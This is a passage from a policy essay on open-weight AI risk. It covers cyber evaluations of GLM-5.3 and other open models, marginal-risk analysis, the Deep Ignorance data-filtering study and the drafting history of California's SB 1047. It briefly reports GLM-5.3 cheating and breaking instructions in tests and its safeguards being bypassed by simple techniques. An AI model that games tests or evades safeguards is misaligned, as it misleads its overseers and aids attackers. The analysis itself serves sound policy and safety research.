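People who share the sponsors' worries have opposed the bill or kept their distance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for a federal AI agency, supports the proposed agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but he rejects the permanent ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. This narrower bill would probably affect open developers much less, because the companies closest to recursive self-improvement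 keep their best models private.

### Whether open weights are the main danger

Some people who want to halt frontier development would leave open models alone. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that self-improving AI is the greatest threat, that open models are not intelligent enough to start the process, and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them for it. On this view, stopping the frontier laboratories does not require a ban on open weights. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open models, but the argument does not depend on that. It holds only if open models stay well behind the frontier.

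Alexander reaches a similar position for tactical reasons. He writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights, and that the few whose proposals would rule them out call this collateral damage. He expects governments to ban dangerous open models after the first disasters, and would rather save the movement's political influence for preventing takeover by superintelligence, which might come without warning. He acknowledges that accepting billion-dollar hacks or anthrax deaths in the meantime sounds callous. He also thinks that open weights may help keep ordinary people from depending on a few companies, and that defenders of open weights deserve a chance to show that the risks are manageable.

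*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* disagrees, arguing that the safeguards Anthropic and others rely on for closed models offer little or no defence once anyone can retrain the model. If so, a law that made the closed laboratories safe would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Some researchers support open release and also work on safety. Casper described powerful open models as "wonderful, terrible and inevitable" in the title of his talk, and told the audience that taking AI safety seriously means taking the risks of open weights seriously. EleutherAI's researchers defend open release and have also looked for safeguards that still work after a model is published. One of their methods is to remove dangerous scientific material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and users have less to extract.

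## How much risk publishing a model's weights adds

The legal disputes between the two coalitions rest on a factual disagreement about how much harm publishing a model's weights adds to what would have happened anyway, known as the marginal risk. Both accept that criminals will misuse AI models and that nobody can recall published weights. Most of the recent evidence about marginal risk concerns hacking, which testers can study by letting a model attack a network they built. They cannot let people make a biological weapon to find out how much the model helped.

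### How to estimate marginal risk

The usual method for assessing this added risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, early 2024). It applies to foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks, when their weights are widely available. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University organised, lists the method's six steps. To illustrate them, suppose a small criminal gang wants to break into companies through a flaw in widely used server software.

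1. Specify the threat. The gang can run ordinary software but cannot write an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. It downloads an open-weight model to write one. The attacker's identity matters because a state intelligence agency already employs people who write exploits, and would gain much less from the same model.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. The gang could buy an exploit, hire a specialist or try to get help from a closed model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find.
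3. Assess the existing defences. The software's maker issues a patch, and well-run companies install it quickly and watch their networks for intruders. If most of the gang's targets do this, even a perfect exploit achieves little.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk. Ideally, an analyst would compare the number of companies the gang breaks into using the new model with the number it would reach by other routes, including older open models. Proof that the model can write the exploit is only part of this.
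5. Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against. Companies can use similar models to find their own weak points. But in jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a software developer argues that models can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that the hard part is deploying the fixes.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analyst might be assuming, for example, that the gang will persist after its first failures, or that real companies are as easy to attack as a test network.

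Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research was insufficient to establish how much publishing a model's weights adds to the risk of threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. Much of the disagreement in 2026 has the same cause, with one side citing what models can do in tests and the other citing how few serious attacks anyone has traced to them.

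The choice of baseline can also mislead. If analysts compare each new open model with the last one, each release may seem to add little risk even as the total grows large. Measuring the total requires a fixed baseline, such as the last date before any open model could write a working exploit.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 conclusion

The US government took much the same approach. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported to President Biden on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised against restricting open weights at that time, but recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act on it, if necessary by limiting access to some models.

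In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report, but another part of the same department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now does much of the testing the report recommended. It has published assessments of several Chinese open-weight models. Models have also become more capable since the report. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. By September a downloadable model could also do this.

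So the 2024 finding is a poor guide to hacking today. There is now much stronger evidence that open models can do dangerous things, but still little evidence on how much damage they add. Citing the report as proof that open weights are safe also leaves out half of its conclusion.

### The gap between open and closed models

The further open models trail closed ones, the longer defenders of computer networks have to prepare. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used outside data to put the gap in general ability at four to eight months. Its July 2026 paper on hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and estimated that the open models were four to seven months behind. The gap had been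 six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

One of their two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight were for experts with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

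In the other test, which was closer to a real break-in, each model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack was a chain of 32 steps that UK AISI estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not among the best at the time.

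UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so attacks on them are easier than attacks on a well-run company would be. But the testers probably underestimated the open models slightly, because they made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The results cover only hacking, so they don't show how far behind open models are in biology.

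Price also matters because an attacker with a cheaper model can afford more failed attempts. At advertised prices, a full run against the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

UK AISI avoided predicting whether open models would repeat closed models' large jump in ability in April. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at first suggested that they might be slow to do so. The testers used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning real flaws into exploits. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's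 choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20. Kimi K3 did make partial progress, and CAISI gave it an overall score of 32%, higher than GLM-5.2's.

If a closed model can already do nearly everything an open one can, defenders of openness can fairly point out that the open model adds little new ability. Publishing its weights may still add risk, because a closed model's host has a much better chance of stopping a hacker.

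### GLM-5.3 and the replies to Anthropic

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and said it would limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

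Z.ai's own results showed that GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities, beating both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In another timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The gap between finding and exploiting flaws is somewhat reassuring, since defenders need to find flaws as much as attackers do, while finished exploits are more useful to attackers.

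Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September, after the weights came out. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that the model could build complete exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but they never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they added that it could also help defenders.

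Blanco (2026) compares the models' abilities more directly in *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language article on a web-hosting company's blog. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On these figures, a model that anyone could download nearly matched one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release less than five months earlier.

Anthropic sells a competing closed model, and its researchers chose a comparison that favours the company. But people without that interest have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI, which had judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. The security firm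 Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The developer at jyn.dev, who had published a similar warning before Anthropic did, noted Anthropic's financial motive but still thought the company was right.

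Some of these scores may overstate GLM-5.3's abilities, because it may have got right answers by cheating. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes how it cheated and broke instructions in other tests by Irregular. This is not unusual, as UK AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. But a willingness to ignore instructions hardly makes a model safer.

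The percentages for GLM-5.3's safeguards also matter less than they seem to, because people who download a model can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2. They can also get around Z.ai's programme for verified users.

The main reply came from Nathan Lambert. In April he called the reaction to Mythos Preview "open-weight fearmongering" and thought people who warned that the world's digital infrastructure would not be ready for an open version were combining too many unknowns. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

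It weakens the case only a little. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer, and a finished exploit does not show which model wrote it. A month is also a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and traced. But Lambert was right that tests of ability are not evidence of damage, and Anthropic had offered no evidence of damage.

By the end of October, after the "Black October" disclosures, Lambert was less confident and expected the exponential rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. He was more cautious about drawing conclusions from a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because that industry has a long history of hacks. The disclosures are also ambiguous evidence. People often report flaws so that others can fix them, and the number of reports doesn't show how many criminals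 found the same flaws or whether those criminals used open models.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

AI has clearly helped people repair software, but these examples don't show that publishing weights helps defenders. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but Anthropic never published that model's weights. Z.ai launched a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, when it announced GLM-5.3, before the model's weights were available.

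The better argument for publication is that it helps the defenders whom such schemes leave out. UK AISI acknowledges that people can run open models without sending data to the provider and can adapt them to particular tasks. This is a large advantage for a hospital or a small security firm that cannot send details of its weaknesses to another company. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay also published by DeepLearning.AI, argues that the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a clear example of why open models make defence easier.

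Joshua Saxe has made the fullest case that AI helps defenders more than attackers. He led work on AI security at Meta and then co-founded a security company, so he knows the field well and has a stake in it. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He says skilled, well-funded attackers can already get into any organisation they choose, so AI adds less to their abilities. He also notes that models that write convincing scam messages have been available for years and have not transformed crime. He wants companies to offer their best closed models widely, with monitoring, and American laboratories to publish more open ones.

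Yet some of what he says supports the other side. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the companies that host them monitor and block abuse. He also accepts that attackers can modify an open model to make it more useful to them than a closed one. If so, publishing a model's weights helps attackers more than the small difference in test scores suggests. The summary of his interview in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* says AI has favoured defenders so far, but warns that states will turn open-weight models into "billion-dollar cyber weapons".

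Saxe says what matters is who adopts the new abilities, how, and how quickly. His optimism is probably weakest here, because defenders vary so much. A large software company can check its code with AI every night, while a small town's water utility may take months to install a patch. Attackers can choose the slowest target. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call for action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning people. On that view, the useful question for governments is how to help slower defenders catch up.

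### Research that both communities have done together

EleutherAI worked with UK AISI to test its method of keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data and published the results in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The collaboration itself matters because EleutherAI is a leading advocate of open AI, while UK AISI exists because of the concerns that motivate advocates of frontier safety.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for some of them they first removed text related to biological threats from the training data. They flagged documents with a quick search for suspicious terms, then used a more careful automatic check to decide which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and the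 researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 steps, and their resistance was more than ten times greater than that of the alternatives the researchers tested.

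The main limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. The models tested were also very small by 2026 standards, and the questions measured what a model knew, not how much it would help someone in a laboratory. Filtering will probably be harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the knowledge needed to write it well, whereas a developer can remove a narrow area of biology without much loss.

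Cooperation between the communities had begun before this experiment. In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University held a second meeting, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, in San Francisco. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part in the event or the six weeks of preparation. They drew up a research agenda, a survey of safety tools for people who build with open models, and a plan for better content filters. They thought openness could make AI safer by allowing independent scrutiny, but found serious gaps, including too few tests in languages other than English and weak protection for models that act as agents. The participants were mostly concerned with helping responsible people use open models safely, and content filters do not stop a criminal who switches them off.

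Stephen Casper, who had also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, and his colleagues took up the harder problem a year later by listing 16 unsolved technical problems. His co-authors included Rishi Bommasani, who had helped devise the marginal-risk method, and Yoshua Bengio. The current version, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), covers only safeguards that work for open-weight releases and that users cannot trivially disable, which excludes filters for harmful output. The problems concern the choice of training data, training methods that resist tampering, more realistic tests, and ways to track what happens to a model after its release. So many unsolved problems suggest that developers can as yet promise little about a model once they have published it.

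### What would change each side's mind

The open-AI coalition asked in 2024 for clear evidence of marginal risk, and a trial could provide it. Researchers would recruit people about as skilled as the gang in the earlier example and randomly divide them into four groups. One group would get ordinary hacking tools, another a closed model with its safeguards on, a third an older open model and the fourth the newest open model. Each group would try to break into the same simulated company while a security team defended it. If the group with the newest open model succeeded far more often than the others, the coalition would find it hard to keep saying that publication adds little risk. A thorough investigation of a real attack could have the same effect if it showed which model the attackers used and why nothing else would have worked.

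The opposite result should change minds in the frontier-safety coalition, at least about hacking. If the newest open model gave people no real advantage over the older one, or if the defenders' own AI cancelled out that advantage, the case for restricting the model on these grounds would be weak. Such a result would do less to calm fears about biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic and no trial can be run to completion. A version of the *Deep Ignorance* result in a model as capable as today's best would be more persuasive there, if the model still lacked the dangerous knowledge after determined retraining and gave a novice little practical help even when supplied with the right documents.

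## California's SB 1047 and responsibility for modified copies

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and over the next seven months he and his colleagues rewrote most of the parts that worried open developers. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopaedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so it never took effect. Its drafts still matter because legislators had to decide, in enforceable language, who is responsible when one person publishes a model and another changes it.

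### What the bill required

The version of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for danger. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Other clauses covered yearly outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster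 called CalCompute.

The bill's critical harms were the disasters its sponsors had warned of, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. "Other grave harms" of comparable severity also counted. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but wanted legislators to delete the $500 million figure, because a developer could hardly estimate the cost of an attack in advance.

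Supporters thought these duties were modest. The blogger thezvi summarised most of them as having a policy, publishing it and following it. Opponents thought the bill would make it too risky to publish a large model. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

### Vouching for what strangers do with a model

The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A developer that could not exclude this could still train and release the model, but needed safeguards to stop anyone from using it to make a modified copy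 that caused a critical harm.

The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, arguing that nobody can test a model that does not exist. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff replied that a developer only had to determine whether it could make the finding, and that most developers probably could not. The Assembly later removed this early exemption, so every developer of a covered model had the same basic duties.

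By June the standard was "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its modified copies posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". In a letter published by Mozilla (2024), Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared a model's developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison works for ordinary models but less well for one that could give real help to someone planning mass murder, because a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities.

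In August legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases, is the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Because the new standard concerned the developer's conduct rather than a promised result, a developer that had tested thoroughly and been unlucky would have had a good defence. Courts would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

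That last comparison might have hurt open developers, because most of their peers at that scale would have been closed laboratories, which can monitor customers and withdraw access. A court might also have decided that open developers should make up for lacking those controls by testing more thoroughly before release.

The change also left in place the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because users can remove an open model's safeguards, the developer of a model capable of such harm would probably have had to keep the weights private, though it might still have been allowed to offer the model as a closed service. No amendment removed this difference, and the sponsors did not want it removed, because the bill was partly meant to prevent such releases.

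The drafts also changed how the bill treated marginal risk. In February, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", which was close to the test that open developers wanted. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this excused too much, because the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could say that anyone can pick up a knife. In June they proposed a narrower exemption for harms caused by publicly accessible information. In August legislators narrowed it again, to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, so that an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers would not qualify.

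But the August amendments also excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing a model. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. The original developer would not be responsible if the criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. This restored much of the February test as a question about causation, and developers would have had to guess beforehand how a court would answer it after a harm occurred.

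### The shutdown requirement

The February text required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning that the model and all its copies and derivatives stopped operating on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". It did not specify whose computers, so it could be read broadly as requiring developers to build in a switch that worked on everyone's machines. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described it as a "kill switch". SIIA (2024), a software trade association, recorded that industry groups opposing the bill objected in May that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control.

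By early June, legislators had limited the shutdown requirement to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, and had added an exception for copies obtained under a standard licence. The Chamber of Commerce found the exception hard to interpret. Later that month, the Assembly committee replaced this language with a simpler list, which defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee's staff wrote that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran a model, and that people who downloaded open models would not find "an immutable kill switch" inside them.

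In a letter to Wiener, the venture fund Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so the requirement seemed to cover every original covered model, wherever it was. The bill could also be read differently, because it classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, and a downloaded file is a copy. But a company deciding whether to publish a model that cost $100 million would not want to rely on that argument.

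The August text closed the gap by also applying the phrase "controlled by a developer" to covered models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, explains that a developer that has released a model's weights does not have to be able to shut down copies that other people use. Operators of large computing clusters still had to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, so they could shut down a copy running on rented machines at that scale.

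This was the bill's most complete concession. It addressed the objection as critics had stated it, and the frontier-safety coalition gave up little, since no developer could have recalled downloaded weights whatever the law required.

### Who answers for a modified copy

The February version of the bill defined a derivative as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. It excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. The bill placed most duties on the developer of the original model, including a duty to place "reasonable requirements" on people who developed derivatives. That developer would have had to guard against harm from a copy even if someone else had retrained it almost beyond recognition.

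Wiener invited suggestions in May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He then said that developers would not be liable if someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Legislators had to decide how much fine-tuning was significant. The early June text moved responsibility from the original developer to the fine-tuner if fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original model. Later in June, the committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations. Anyone who used that much to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties of the original developer.

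The committee's staff doubted that either threshold was set correctly. The original developer would have to vouch for its model even after fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible", they wrote. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. The staff proposed letting regulators adjust the threshold from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

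That alarmed people who built on open models, because regulators could have lowered the threshold to an amount that small companies use. In August legislators added a cost test that no agency could change. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would never count as a developer or have duties under the bill. They also clarified that only a person's own fine-tuning counted, since someone who downloads an open model may not know how much work others have done on it.

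The $10 million threshold protected people who modified models, but it did little for the companies that published them, because a modified copy below the threshold remained the original developer's responsibility. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of large open-weight models, was one of those companies.

### One model and two modified copies

Suppose A trains a model with 3×10^26 operations for $120 million and publishes the weights. A's tests leave too much doubt for the model to qualify for the early exemptions, but not enough to forbid its release. B fine-tunes the model for $2 million, which buys about 5×10^24 operations. C spends $12 million fine-tuning it and gets slightly cheaper computing power, enough for just over 3×10^25 operations. Their duties under each version of the bill would have been as follows.

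| Version | A, the original developer | B, who spends $2 million | C, who spends $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Full duties, extending to both modified copies | Almost none, apart from any terms A sets | The same as B |
| Early June | Full duties, extending to both modified copies | Almost none | Almost none, because C used only about 10% of A's computing power |
| Late June | Full duties, extending to B's copy | None | Full duties, as the developer of a new covered model |
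| August | Reasonable care, extending to B's copy | None, and no agency could change this | Full duties, with the standard of reasonable care |

Under the August text, C would have had to write and publish its own protocol before it began fine-tuning, test the result before releasing it, hire an auditor each year and be able to shut down the copies it controlled. A would no longer have been responsible for C's model as a derivative. But in its own tests, A would still have had to consider whether someone like C could use its model to create another covered model that might cause a critical harm.

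Computing power mattered as well as price. If D had paid more for its chips and gotten only 2×10^25 operations for $12 million, D would have had no duties under the bill, and A would have remained responsible for D's copy.

Suppose B removes the safeguards and someone uses B's copy to attack a power grid. B would have had no duties under SB 1047, although other laws on negligence and crime would still have applied. The Attorney General could have sued A, but would have had to show that A had broken one of its duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care, and that the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training ($12 million for A), or 30% for later violations, plus damages. A could not have used its licence to avoid this liability, because the bill voided any contract term that shifted it to someone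 in exchange for using the developer's product.

Open developers could reasonably find this lopsided, since B did the dangerous work and A had the duties. The sponsors reasoned that only A could have tested the model before anyone else had a copy, and that putting the duty on B would have meant covering thousands of small fine-tuners. Both points are fair. Any rule that spares B will either make A responsible or leave nobody with a special duty to prevent the harm.

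The final wording had an apparent mistake on this point. Read literally, it treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would have included D's copy and excluded B's, the opposite of what one would expect. The drafters probably meant to include B's, because the section-by-section guide describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. The mistake might not have helped A much, because A also had to consider whether its original model would materially enable a critical harm. But it concerned the critics' main complaint about the bill, which was unclear responsibility for modified copies.

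### What Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked for

The three organisations sent their letter on 8 August 2024, a week before Wiener announced his amendments. They supported the goal of responsible development, thanked Wiener's staff for listening, and applauded CalCompute for giving more researchers access to computing power. But they thought the bill would harm researchers and small businesses that depend on open models, and said it needed changes to its "fundamental structure". They made four main requests.

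They asked legislators to define "reasonable assurance" more clearly, in consultation with open-source developers, academics and businesses. The legislators instead replaced the phrase with a standard that courts had long used, and listed factors to consider. This met the purpose of the request, though people could still disagree about what "reasonable" meant.

Legislators only partly met the request about certifying outcomes. The signatories objected to having to identify, before training, specific tests that would show a model and its derivatives were safe. The August text let developers record the tests before release instead, and required reasonable care rather than assurance. Developers still had to evaluate the risk from derivatives and take care to prevent it.

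The third request concerned the Frontier Model Division, a state agency that the bill would have created to receive certifications, issue guidance, charge fees and, from 2027, decide which models the law covered. The signatories wanted it to update the thresholds regularly, in consultation with outsiders, and to relax them as models proved harmless. In August legislators removed the division and gave its main remaining powers to the existing Government Operations Agency, supervised by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with one seat for the open-source community. The amended bill required the agency to update the computing thresholds every year in line with scientific evidence, but did not let it change the $100 million and $10 million figures. This met much of the request, though the instructions did not expressly require the agency to raise a threshold once models above it had proved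 safe.

The signatories also wanted a broader definition of open-source AI, perhaps written with the Open Source Initiative, because many developers publish models with some restrictions on use. Earlier drafts had defined an open-source model as one that is freely available and may be freely modified and redistributed. Legislators deleted the definition instead of broadening it. The deletion did not directly harm open developers, because their duties had never depended on the term, but it left the final bill without a category to which a later exemption could apply.

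The amendments largely met the three requests about wording and procedure. But the first developer still had to consider what other people might do with its model, which was what the signatories most objected to.

Mozilla still opposed the bill when it went to the governor. In a statement, Mozilla acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but predicted that the bill would make AI more closed and less safe. Its only specific example was the board's power over computing thresholds, a weaker complaint than those in the letter because the final bill required yearly updates and fixed the dollar figures in law. Mozilla asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks".

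### Andreessen Horowitz, the AI Alliance and the model companies

On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener complained about what the investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) were telling start-up founders. In an interview with Lawfare, he said that some people at a16z kept claiming the bill would send developers to prison, which he called "absolutely false".

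The fund's reply of 2 August correctly noted that the July text still required company officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and that the threshold for fine-tuning had no minimum cost. Legislators changed both within weeks. But the fund was wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill classed most modified copies as derivatives, but it imposed duties on developers, and a person who made a small modification was not a developer. The fund also argued that start-ups would easily pass the $100 million threshold, citing companies that had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold measured spending on the computing power for one model.

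Some of the fund's other objections would have applied to almost any state law on frontier models. It argued that SB 1047 would unconstitutionally burden trade between states and would reach developers with no connection to California. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide. House Science Committee Democrats made a more practical argument in a published letter, saying that if California stopped a developer from publishing a modified copy, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could download it. That is a good argument for federal rules, though a state law could still influence the large developers based in California.

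The AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta with Hugging Face among its early members, had opposed the bill since May. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported its members' complaint that companies have little or no control over a model once someone has downloaded it. After the August amendments, the Alliance still opposed the bill and backed a veto, arguing that the burdens on open-source development would make start-ups more reliant on proprietary systems. Its statement did not mention the amendments on shutdown or fine-tuning.

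The largest model developers did not split over the bill according to whether their models were open or closed. Meta opposed it, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* listed Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the prominent critics, alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI, whose best models were closed, also opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should make such rules. In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was amended, and legislators adopted several of the company's suggestions, including removing the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he said he was not certain.

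These positions are some evidence against the idea that closed laboratories wanted the bill in order to suppress open competitors, since OpenAI would have gained as much as Anthropic from suppressing them. They also show how far the August amendments went to satisfy Anthropic, a company with closed models, whose main concerns had been the new agency and penalties before any harm occurred. Removing the agency and narrowing the penalties also helped open developers, but neither change dealt with responsibility for modified copies.

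### The veto

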